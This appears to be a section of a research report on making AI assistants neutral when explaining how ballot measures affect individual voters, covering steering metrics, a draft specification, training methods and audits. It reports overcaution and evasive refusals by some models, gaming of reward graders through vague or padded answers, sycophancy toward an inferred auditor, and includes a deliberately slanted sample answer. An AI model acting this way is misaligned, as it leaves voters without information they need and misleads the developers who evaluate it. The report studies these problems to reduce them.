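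|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | She keeps any mistaken beliefs |
| Avoidance | A general explanation of sales taxes | She doesn't learn what this one would cost her |
| Reasonable pluralism | All reasonable views of the measure | The answer is long, and someone has to decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | A slanted answer with a label that says so | It may sway her anyway |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | It can't be personal |
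| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches her politics | It reinforces what she already believes |
| System transparency | Published information about the model's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse her |

Uniform neutrality comes closest to neutral treatment, but taken literally it rules out personal answers. An assistant could instead apply the same rules to everyone and vary its answers only with the relevant household facts. A yoga teacher and a firearms instructor with the same relevant facts would then get the same answer.

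Stray and colleagues instead define a response as neutral if both sides approve of it equally and no other response would please one side more without pleasing the other less. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated AI responses on 20 divisive issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, a response with one paragraph for each side scored 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Of the eight kinds of response tested, this kind came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues.

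This is a good way to find out whether both sides trust an answer, but it can't replace checking the content, because readers won't object when an answer omits an effect they have never heard of. The researchers also deliberately chose questions about values, while the size of a renter's tax bill is a question of fact.

### Measuring steering against a fuller account

If an answer is allowed to change votes, a definition of steering needs something other than the original vote to compare it with. One option is how the same voters would respond to a more complete account:

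**steering = support after this answer − support after a fuller reference account of the same facts**

Support here means the percentage of people who would vote "yes". The answer and the reference account must describe the same measure, household and year. A positive result means the answer pushes voters towards "yes", and a negative one means it pushes them towards "no".

Suppose 40% of a group of renters support the county sales tax at first. Support would rise to 46% if they read the assistant's answer, or to 52% if they read the reference account instead. The answer raises support by only half as much as the full facts would, perhaps because it leaves out rent assistance, so steering is 46 − 52 = −6 points. Someone who compared only the renters' opinions before and after the answer would have seen a 6-point rise and suspected a push towards "yes".

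The change in support therefore has two parts:

**change in support = effect of the full information + steering**

In the example, 6 = 12 + (−6). A refusal would leave support at 40%, so by this measure it would steer the renters by −12 points, which quantifies the complaint that silence favours one side.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar comparison, measuring how much an AI changed people's beliefs relative to a group that had only a static information card.

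The formula has several weaknesses. It gives an average, which can hide opposite effects on different voters. It can't distinguish a slanted phrase from a missing effect or a plain mistake, so someone has to check the facts first. A fuller account can be worse if it confuses or tires readers, because they may then lean towards "no", and a clear, fair answer would appear to steer voters towards "yes". The order and wording of the reference account can also affect the result, though averaging the results of several versions would reduce their influence.

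### Who writes the reference account

Colorado's legislative staff already write something close to a reference account for the state's voter guide, and the reactions to their drafts on Proposition 121 show how hard it is to satisfy everyone. Ben Murrey of the Independence Institute called one sentence about the state's revenue "true but misleading via omission". The staff added a sentence about other sources of revenue, but this did not satisfy him. Another commenter, Penn Pfiffner, complained that the draft concentrated on how much the wealthy would save and ignored that everyone's tax would fall in the same proportion. The draft did say that all taxpayers would pay 3.3% less, but only in its final paragraph, so he and the staff disagreed mostly about prominence.

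The Colorado Sun (2022) attributes even the guide's table of savings by income group to a law that Democratic legislators passed in 2021. A reference account built around that table would reflect those legislators' choice of what voters should see.

If the AI company wrote the account itself, it would be setting the standard for its own product. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that companies can't credibly evaluate themselves, and recommend panels of experts with varied backgrounds and opinions. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds such evaluations, so they have an interest in this conclusion. When their experts applied a shared standard of neutrality to AI answers about the news, agreement was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is fairly high, but experts following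 the same instructions still disagreed on some answers. Goldfarb and colleagues settle such cases by majority vote as a last resort, which would give the losing campaign little reason to accept the result.

One way to reduce the problem is to use two reference accounts. Each campaign would approve one as complete, and an independent editor would check both for accuracy. Suppose 45% of voters support a measure after reading the opponents' account and 55% after reading the supporters' account. If 60% support it after reading the assistant's answer, the answer steers them towards "yes" compared with either account. If 50% do, it steers them towards "yes" compared with the opponents' account and towards "no" compared with the supporters'. The campaigns would still argue about which facts are relevant, but everyone could see whether that disagreement affected the result. Officials or a panel would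 have to write the account themselves if a measure had no campaigns.

### A draft specification

The following rules are this report's synthesis of the research and existing rules, and no company or official body has adopted them. They apply only when a voter asks how a measure would affect her.

1. State the baseline and the year. Normally the baseline is what happens if the measure fails. Add a later year if the result changes much over time.
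2. Give a range if a fact is missing or the outcome depends on a later decision, and explain what would lead to each end of it.
3. Show gains and losses in the same units, such as dollars per year. If an effect has no sensible dollar value, describe it in words, with as much care for benefits as for costs.
4. Name effects on other people in one consistent place, after the household's own result, whichever side they favour.
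5. Attribute each disputed forecast to whoever made it.
6. Use only household facts that change the result.
7. Do not infer the voter's politics. If she mentions them, keep the facts the same.

These rules don't determine which effects to include. For that, the assistant would still need a published list.

### Two answers for one taxpayer

Suppose a Colorado renter with $60,000 of taxable income had asked in October 2022 what Proposition 121 would do to her in 2023. This answer follows the draft specification:

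> If Proposition 121 passes, you could end up anywhere from about $40 worse off to $90 better off in 2023, depending mostly on whether the state collects more than its legal limit and has to refund the surplus. State staff expect a surplus. In that case, your income tax would be $60 to $90 lower, but your refund could shrink by about $85 to $130 if everyone gets an equal amount. Without a surplus, you would pay $90 less tax and have no refund to lose, but the state would have about $413 million a year less for services such as schools and prisons. The tax cut would save more dollars for people who earn more than you and fewer for people who earn less. Common Sense Institute, a think tank, forecasts that Coloradans would save $1.6 billion in total over five years but would pay more in 2024 because of smaller refunds.

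The lower saving of $60 assumes the temporary rate of 4.50%. That cut would already return about a third of the $412.6 million to taxpayers, so the measure would reduce other refunds by only the remaining two-thirds, or about $86 each. The renter would be about $26 worse off. The answer's worst case of $40 is rounded up from her $38 loss at a rate of 4.55%.

The next answer contains no false statement but breaks most of the rules:

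> Good news! Proposition 121 lowers your income tax. You would pay $90 a year less than at the permanent rate of 4.55%, and state staff estimate an average cut of $119. Everyone gets the same percentage cut. The state already collects more than it is allowed to keep, and its staff expect no loss of money for services through 2023–24. With rent to pay, you may be glad of a lower tax bill.

This version leaves out refunds. That is especially misleading next to the sentence about services, since services would lose nothing in those years only because smaller refunds would cover the cost. The $119 average is also a poor guide to what most people would save. In the staff's table, more than half of taxpayers are in the two lowest income groups, which save an average of $7 and $23, while taxpayers with incomes of $1 million or more save an average of $6,647 and pull the overall average up. The renter's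 rent also has no effect on her income tax.

An answer that leans towards "no" could use the same table. According to the official draft's argument against the measure, about 75% of taxpayers would save less than $63, while people with incomes over $1 million would receive nearly half of the total savings. The Colorado Sun (2022) also reported the 75% figure. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because a cut from 4.55% would save anyone with over $42,000 of taxable income, including this renter, more than $63.

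### Hard cases

Some measures plainly benefit the person asking. Amendment 87 saves the same renter $245 a year without reducing her refunds. An assistant should tell her this in its first sentence and not search for a downside to balance it, since neutral treatment doesn't require equal results. It should still cover the higher taxes on other people and the dispute about the economy in their usual place. Her gain doesn't mean she should vote yes, because she may care more about those other effects than the $245.

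If she asks for a recommendation, the assistant can ask which effects matter most to her and give a conditional answer. For the county sales tax, it might suggest "no" if her own budget matters most, or "yes" if helping homeless people matters most and she thinks the services will work. If she wants the best case for one side, the assistant can write it and say that it is one-sided. Fisher and colleagues warn that a biased answer can influence people even when they know about the bias, so the assistant should also offer the other side's case.

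Other users want only the dollar figure. For Proposition 121, the assistant could reply, "Between about $40 worse off and $90 better off in 2023 than if it fails, depending on refunds." Because the user asked for a brief answer, the assistant can leave out the forecast and the effects on other people, but it must mention the refunds, which could turn her gain into a loss in a surplus year. For any short answer, an assistant can check whether a missing item would reverse the result.

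The hardest case is a measure on which most of the evidence points one way. Critics of neutrality worry about false balance, or presenting a weak claim as equal to a strong one. Fisher and colleagues note that this can mislead users about which views are credible. Some participants in the study by Stray and colleagues made the same complaint about balanced responses. One wrote of a response about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

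Wikipedia's policy offers a partial solution. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) bases its definition of neutrality on that policy, which requires articles to present significant views fairly and in proportion, without exaggerating fringe views or stating seriously contested claims as facts. An assistant can apply this to each claim about a measure separately. It can state without an opposing view that Amendment 87 raises taxes on very high incomes, because that is in the law. Any figure for how many wealthy people will leave Colorado as a result is a forecast, so the assistant should attribute each estimate and say how strong the evidence for it is. Whether wealthy people ought to pay more is a question of values, so the assistant should present both sides fairly, even if the evidence on migration strongly favours one.

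Stray and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate facts from values so neatly, partly because people disagree about which sources to trust. The separation will sometimes fail, but an assistant can still tell the renter that two forecasts differ because they are based on different assumptions about migration, which is more useful than only summarizing each forecast.

### Paternalism and evasiveness

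Some users may find the specification paternalistic, since the renter asked about herself and received a paragraph about other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes two ways for a state to respect people. It can respect their ability to examine and revise their views, and give them reasons for what it does, or it can respect the views they already hold. The extra paragraph fits the first kind of respect but may conflict with the second, because it raises considerations she didn't ask about. The intrusion is small, though, because the paragraph is always in the same place and she can skip it or ask the assistant to leave it out.

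The first kind of respect could also justify a less neutral assistant. Some philosophers think a state may promote a good way of life if it openly gives citizens its reasons. Similarly, an assistant with good reasons to oppose a measure could respect the renter by arguing against it. But its reasons might be wrong, and it would repeat them to everyone who asked. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots persuaded people in opposite directions using mostly accurate claims, so voters' ability to judge the arguments is a weak safeguard.

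The opposite complaint is that neutral answers are evasive. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores symmetry and helpfulness separately because a model can appear balanced by being equally cautious with everyone. Fisher and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, avoided 16.7% of their questions about universal human rights and gave several viewpoints in answer to another 68.8%, although the researchers thought these questions deserved direct answers.

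The draft specification could encourage the same habit if a developer widened the range for every uncertainty. The range from −$40 to +$90 includes zero, but the renter learns what would decide the result and which outcome the staff expected. If it's unclear whether "$60,000" is her salary or taxable income, the assistant should ask. She would learn almost nothing from a range widened to ±$500 to be safe, even though it treated both sides alike.

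## Training a model to follow the definition

To get a model to follow rules like those in the draft specification, a developer can put them in the instructions the model reads before each conversation, train the model on example answers, or train it with a reward for good answers. Anthropic, for example, combines instructions with a reward.

### Instructions and an official guide

A system prompt is text that an AI developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The developer can also add retrieval, in which software searches a trusted source, such as the official voter guide, and gives the model the relevant pages along with the voter's question. Neither changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so the developer can correct a rule or replace a page within minutes.

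Retrieval supplies facts that are too recent to be in the model's training data. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time in a test with more than 600 election prompts. In the remaining cases they presumably answered from memory, which would be risky for a measure drafted after their training ended.

Instructing a model to be neutral can make its answers more neutral but less useful. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tested PaLM 2, an older Google model, on controversial questions. A short instruction to write from a neutral point of view raised the share of neutral answers on one set of topics from 43% to about 80%. But fewer answers contained supporting details, and more than twice as many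 oversimplified the issue.

Phan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness. The model's score for treating both sides with the same tone and framing rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company's system prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof.

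The *CivicChats* chatbot draws on Ballotpedia and can search the web. Its team says that behaviour induced by prompting "is often fragile" and wants to find out which data and training methods would make it dependable.

### Fine-tuning on example answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a set of questions with good answers. For each example, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make each word of the answer more likely. After enough examples, the model should state the baseline and the year without being told to.

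Hoffmann and colleagues had four writers from different backgrounds produce 300 answers on 89 topics and criticise each other's drafts. A first draft of three neutral answers took an hour or two. Raters then scored every answer from 0 to 5 for neutrality. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2 on the best 132, adjusting only a small add-on of about 6 million numbers. When also given the instruction, the model gave neutral answers on new topics about 98% of the time.

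Adjusting the whole model worked less well. The model included supporting details in 80% of its answers on topics from the training set, but in only 54% of its answers on new topics. That drop is a serious weakness for ballot measures, which are usually new.

Fine-tuning also teaches a model any slant in the examples. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on a mixture of progressive and conservative answers. Its even-handedness score fell from 82.0% to 49.8%, so the opposing slants evidently did not cancel out. When the researchers labelled each example with its slant during training and asked for an unbiased answer afterwards, the score was 64.8%. A Claude model graded the answers and a related model had written the examples, so the exact figures are uncertain.

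A slant can also spread from one subject to another. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning a model on right-leaning material about race also changes its leaning on the economy. A developer who added examples about rent control would therefore have to recheck the model's answers about taxes.

Training examples also go out of date when a developer changes its guidelines, as OpenAI did just before the midterms. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that a fixed set of examples keeps teaching the old policy after such a change.

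### Training with a reward

Reinforcement learning needs questions and a way to score answers, but no example answers. The model writes answers, a grading model or people score them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. People can't score every answer, so developers often train a reward model to predict human ratings.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their reward model on all 300 rated answers. Of these, 128 were poor, and most of the poor ones were biased. The writers had found biased answers quicker and more enjoyable to write. The researchers then used the reward model to train the fine-tuned model further. The table shows the results on 30 topics outside the training set.

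| Method | Neutral | Has supporting details | Oversimplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 54.7% | 27.0% |
| Instruction | 79.7% | 30.7% | 57.0% |
| Instruction and fine-tuning | 97.7% | 66.0% | 31.3% |
| Instruction, fine-tuning and reward | 99.3% | 86.0% | 9.3% |

Most of the gain in neutrality came before training with the reward, which mainly made the answers more informative. The grading model agreed with the human verdict on 95% of the original 300 answers, so the final gain of 1.6 points in neutrality is small compared with its error rate. The reward also worked less well without the fine-tuning. In that case, 84.3% of answers were neutral, slightly fewer than when the researchers picked the best of ten answers from the original model.

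The trained model still made up facts. Its grader checked whether an answer contained details, not whether they were true, and an invented figure could mislead a renter even in an otherwise balanced answer. Hoffmann and colleagues also leave open how neutrality should be defined. Their definition deliberately treats widespread moral views as equal to peer-reviewed studies. This may suit a debate about the drinking age, but it would be a poor rule for explaining what a tax costs.

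Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit written traits, a process it calls character training. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to present objective data without suggesting that the user needs to change her mindset. The second trait discourages steering, but a grader who applied it too strictly might penalise an answer that corrects a renter who overestimates her tax. Anthropic calls the process experimental. The high even-handedness scores it published in 2025 came from finished models with the system prompt in place, so they don't show how much the training contributed.

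Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. Training raised its score for consistent tone and framing from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 graded this test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had supplied the scores during training. Three other graders also found large improvements, though one put the final score for tone and framing at only 45.2%.

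For open questions about a political topic, they multiplied two scores:

**reward = balance points × helpfulness points**

A balanced answer gets 4 balance points, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. A substantive answer gets 3 helpfulness points, a noncommittal one 1 and a broken one 0. The two scores are multiplied, so a balanced, substantive answer earns 12, a slightly slanted, substantive one earns 6, and a balanced but noncommittal one earns only 4. Phan and colleagues report that rewarding balance alone pushes a model towards caution, while rewarding helpfulness alone pushes it towards accepting whatever slant the question has.

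### An illustrative reward for personal-impact answers

None of these rewards checks a household's figure. The following formula, invented for illustration, does:

**reward = accuracy + coverage − |quality of this answer − quality of the mirror answer|**

Accuracy is 1 if the answer gives the right figure, or a range that contains it, and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of relevant effects on a published list that the answer mentions. A grader rates quality from 0 to 1.

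The mirror answer is the model's answer to the same renter about a measure with the opposite effects. For the invented county sales tax, the mirror measure would repeal an existing half-cent tax, saving her $100 a year, and end the services that tax pays for.

Suppose the list has the same four effects as before: the tax, rent assistance, fewer people sleeping on the streets and a shelter on her block. Answer A reads:

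> If the measure passes, you would pay about $100 a year more in sales tax than if it fails, assuming you spend $20,000 a year on taxable goods. The county would spend the money on rent assistance, which you might be able to get if you fell behind, and on services meant to reduce the number of people sleeping on the streets near you. It would also open a shelter on your block.

Answer B comes from another model:

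> The measure would cost you $100 a year in sales tax and pay for various public services.

With made-up quality ratings, the scores would be:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage | 4 of 4 = 1 | 1 of 4 = 0.25 |
| Quality of this answer | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Quality of the mirror answer | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Reward | 1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75 |

The second model described the services in detail when a measure would end them, but not when one would create them. A reader could not discover this difference from Answer B alone.

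### How a model can score well with bad answers

A model that refuses to discuss either measure gets 0 for accuracy and coverage and has no quality gap, so its reward is 0, which is lower than either sample answer's. But an answer that gets a figure wrong, covers one effect out of four and has a quality gap of 0.5 would score −0.25, so a model that often made such mistakes could learn to refuse. Phan and colleagues discourage this on their helpfulness prompts by giving refusals −4 points, the lowest possible reward.

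Vagueness is a bigger problem. Consider this answer:

> The measure could cost you between $0 and $500 a year, and it may affect rent assistance, homelessness and a shelter near you.

The range contains the right figure and the sentence mentions all four effects. If the mirror answer is equally vague, the reward is 2, higher than the 1.9 for Answer A. The developer would have to deduct points for needlessly wide ranges and reward the quality of the answers as well as how equal it is.

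Anthropic reports in an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude* that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed although one said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained never to take a stance. On one set of questions, 96% of its answers were neutral, but the researchers also report that this training caused "extremely undesirable behavior."

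Length can mislead a grader too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research showing that grading models prefer longer answers more strongly than people do, and that reward models have the same preference. A model could then raise a weak answer's quality rating by giving the $100 in three different units without explaining the rent assistance. The two answers would be equally long, but the padded one would still be worse. Anthropic adds that comparing length alone would not detect wording that is more persuasive on one side.

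The grader may also have a political leaning. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three models to grade a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. If a developer gave the highest reward at zero, the model would learn to write answers about a fifth of the way from the balanced one to the right-leaning one, assuming the scale is evenly spaced. The balanced answer may really have leaned left, but the scores don't show whether it did. The graders largely agreed with one another, so averaging their scores wouldn't remove a leaning they share.

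Asking graders narrower questions might help. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), graders mark specific faults, such as leaving out one side's facts or hedging only one side's claims, and the majority decides. A developer can check these verdicts against the text more easily than a score for overall balance.

Developers could also have people from both sides rate the answers. Stray and colleagues found that balanced answers lost less than 10% of the approval that one-sided answers received. The reward could be the lower of the two sides' approval ratings, so a model would gain nothing by pleasing only one side. Coverage would still need its own score, because raters may not notice when an answer leaves out an effect.

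### Ignoring a voter's job but not her income

The illustrative reward doesn't test whether a yoga teacher and a firearms instructor get the same answer. Consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues studied, could address this. They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the user also suggested a wrong one. The training made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models less sycophantic. Because the training examples come from the model's own answers, a developer can easily produce new ones when the guidelines change. For a ballot measure, the developer would train the model to give the firearms instructor the answer it gives when she doesn't mention her job.

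The training risks teaching the model to ignore personal details in general, including her income. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested four versions of the method on two small models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Changing the training answers in one version to reflect whether a hint was right mostly just weakened the training's effect.

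The same may not happen with income, because the calculation needs income, while a hint is only somebody's opinion. Still, a developer should check that the figure changes when the income does. The position of a detail in the prompt also matters. When Gupta and colleagues put every training hint at the start of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong hints at the end. A model trained only on voters who mention their jobs first might still tailor its answer to a voter who mentions hers last.

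### Why a tool should do the calculation

A separate calculator avoids part of this problem. If it receives only the renter's income, spending and other relevant facts, her job can't affect the figure, though it can still affect the words around it.

Training a model to know the figures would also be impractical. Every election brings new rules, and a model that had learned Colorado's tax rate might keep using the old rate after voters changed it. A programmer can update a calculator just by replacing the old rate.

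A model that does its own arithmetic may also accept a wrong number if the user insists on it. Harris and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, whether users' one-digit sums were correct. It accepted 47.4% of the wrong sums, and about 48% after training with a reward that favoured agreement. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but a renter who insists that the tax will cost her $300 could still influence an answer that the model worked out itself, though not a calculator's result.

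The developer would still have to train the model to ask for missing facts, enter them correctly into the calculator and keep to the result when the voter objects. The accuracy part of the reward could score each of these steps.

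## Auditing answers and their effect on votes

During training, a developer usually scores its assistant using a grader and questions it chose itself, so someone else should test the finished product. No single test covers everything that can go wrong when an assistant explains how a measure would affect a particular voter.

| Test | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator check | Compares each figure with the result from tax and benefit software | A slanted answer with correct figures |
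| Paired prompts | Asks about the measure from two opposing political directions | An effect missing from both answers |
| Identity swap | Changes a political cue but not the household's facts | A slant that every voter receives |
| Language comparison | Asks the same question in each language voters use | Faults that all the versions share |
| Ratings by people | Has supporters and opponents judge the answers | Effects that the raters have never heard of |
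| Randomised trial | Compares the votes of people who read different answers | Which part of the answer changed votes |

A computer can run the first four tests on thousands of answers in a day. The other two need people, and a trial needs a great many.

### Changing the household, then the politics

To check the figures, an auditor invents a set of households, calculates the measure's effect on each with software such as PolicyEngine, and asks the assistant about each one. Some of the households should be close to an income limit, where small mistakes matter most. The auditor can also change one relevant fact at a time. If the Colorado renter's taxable income rises from $60,000 to $80,000, the assistant's estimate of her saving from Amendment 87 should rise from $245 to $285.

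An identity-swap test keeps the relevant facts fixed and changes a political or social cue, such as the voter's party. The saving should stay at $245, and the answer should cover the same effects with the same care. An assistant that ignored everything about the user would pass this test, so the auditor also needs to check that the answer changes when the relevant facts change.

An auditor needs many answers for each version because a model's output is partly random. Suppose an assistant mentions rent assistance in 80% of its answers to the yoga teacher and 60% of its answers to the firearms instructor. If the auditor asks once as each of them, there is a 56% chance that the two answers will match on this point, and a 12% chance that only the firearms instructor will hear about rent assistance. To detect the gap reliably, the auditor needs about 80 answers for each version.

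The auditor should also try cues in both political directions and a version with no cue. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports an experiment that gave six leading models three political questionnaires and varied only the asker's stated identity. The answers barely changed when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, but a cue in the other direction moved them eight times as far. An auditor who tried only the progressive cue would have concluded that the models ignored the asker's politics.

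The audit itself may also affect the models' answers. When the researchers gave no identity and asked the models to guess who was asking, the models named an auditor, a researcher or an academic. In 75% of cases, they predicted that this person expected the Democratic-leaning answer. A model's guess about its user doesn't prove what shaped its answers, but it is a good reason to write test questions that look like a voter's messages rather than a survey.

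Audits should test the user's party and opinion separately. "I'm a Republican" states an identity and "this is a tax grab" states an opinion, a distinction that *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* also makes. The prompt should present the party as the user's own, because "You are a Republican" tells the model to play a role, which is a different test.

CORDA's public test suite *policy_impact_personalization* contains questions similar to the renter's. Most of its eight tasks ask how a policy would affect the person asking, and the right answer depends on who that person is. For instance, if an election worker asks about longer polling hours, the answer should mention longer shifts. All eight tasks concern voting rules, so none has a dollar figure to check.

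CORDA's results also show why auditors should check their graders. Two models correctly refused to help someone discourage particular groups from voting, but an automatic scorer recorded both as having answered. The site also reports a gap of 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the scores for answers to an elderly voter and a journalist who asked about the same voter ID law. But that figure compares a placeholder score of 0.50 on one criterion with a perfect score on another. Within any single criterion, the average scores for the two askers differ by at most 0.08.

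Some slants show up only when answers to many voters are compared. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four chatbots with the voting advice applications (VAAs) Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the shares at 30% for the far-right PVV and 25% for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Several other parties almost never came first, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

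The two VAAs are an imperfect standard because they often disagree with each other. But a chatbot is failing by any standard if it hardly ever recommends a party to people who share all of that party's positions, and no single voter could have noticed this. For a ballot measure, the auditor can similarly count how often the assistant mentions each effect to the households it applies to.

### Paired prompts and the companies' own scores

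In a paired-prompt test, the auditor asks two questions that differ only in political direction and compares the quality and tone of the answers. For the county sales tax, the pair might be "Why should I be glad about this tax?" and "Why should I be worried about it?" An assistant that answers one question with three detailed paragraphs and the other with a few bullet points has treated the two sides unequally.

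Anthropic's November 2025 version of this test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as about equal. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, while the other models had one. All six models are now old, but Anthropic published the questions and grading instructions, so anyone can test newer ones.

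When GPT-5 graded a sample of the pairs, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The models' higher agreement doesn't show that their grades are correct, because both could be making the same mistakes.

An assistant with a perfect score on Anthropic's test could still make the worst mistake in the slanted answer about Colorado's Proposition 121, which was leaving out the smaller tax refunds. If both answers in a pair leave them out, the answers match in detail but both mislead the voter. The test also covers only one reply to one short message, so it can't show whether the assistant gives way when the voter pushes back.

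OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades each answer separately. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. The grader, a version of GPT-5, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
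- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among OpenAI's older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, particularly charged liberal ones. A ballot audit should therefore include questions worded as angry voters would ask them, as well as calmly worded ones.

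OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses had nothing to do with politics. If one in 200 was political, for example, up to 2% of the political responses could have been biased. The test left out web search, which an assistant needs for any measure newer than its training data.

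### How models voted in 48 Swiss referendums

Many academic audits measure a model's own political positions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether those positions carry over to real ballot measures.

The first part of the study used Smartvote, the Swiss VAA, whose questions cover proposals such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler put the 75 questions to 72 models in German and compared 66 of them with 184 members of the National Council, the larger house of parliament. All 66 were to the left of the average member. In general, the further right a party was, the less the models' answers matched its positions.

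Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official booklet texts for 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to answer only "yes" or "no". In the main version, the models received only the short summary. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of these questions in German, which left eight models to compare.

On the referendums, the models agreed most with parties in the centre. On Smartvote they were 4 points closer to the left-wing Social Democrats than to the Centre party, but on the referendums they were 22 points closer to the Centre party. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether it would vote with the left or the right on the referendums. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with eight models a correlation had to be about 0.7 or more to be statistically significant.

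Grok 4.20 voted "no" on 45 of the 48 measures (94%) and Mistral Large on 40 (83%). Grok rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates (91% and 94%), so its votes showed a bias against change, which a left-right scale can't detect.

Barmettler thinks such an aversion may also explain the shift to the centre. Left-wing parties recommend "yes" more often, so a model that rejects concrete proposals will disagree with those parties more. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well, but the other six models didn't vote "no" significantly more than half the time. The change from Smartvote's four possible answers to two may also have affected the size of the shift.

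Some models' answers may reflect vote results in their training data rather than an assessment of the proposals. GPT-5.4's answers matched the majority of Swiss voters on 47 of the 48 measures, including 12 of the 13 closest. Random guessing would match at least 12 of those 13 about once in 600 attempts. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on votes held after a model's release, but some models had only eight such votes. Auditors can avoid the problem by testing models on measures before election day.

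### The same measure in another language

Barmettler asked the models every referendum question in each of Switzerland's four national languages, using the government's translations. The table shows how often five of the models gave the same answer in all four languages, and how often they answered "yes" in each.

| Model | Same answer in all four | German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
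| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral refused 42% of the questions in Romansh, which only about 60,000 people speak regularly, so its 82% in that language comes from about 28 answers. Llama's 94% in Italian is harder to dismiss. The models' German and French answers did not differ in the way German-speaking and French-speaking voters do, so the models were probably not imitating local opinion.

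Refusal rates also varied with language and prompt length. Gemini refused 98% of the short German questions but only 13% when the prompt included the full booklet text, with the arguments on both sides. Grok did the reverse in French, refusing under 9% of the short questions and at least half of the longer ones. An auditor who tested only one language and one length could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how often either model refuses.

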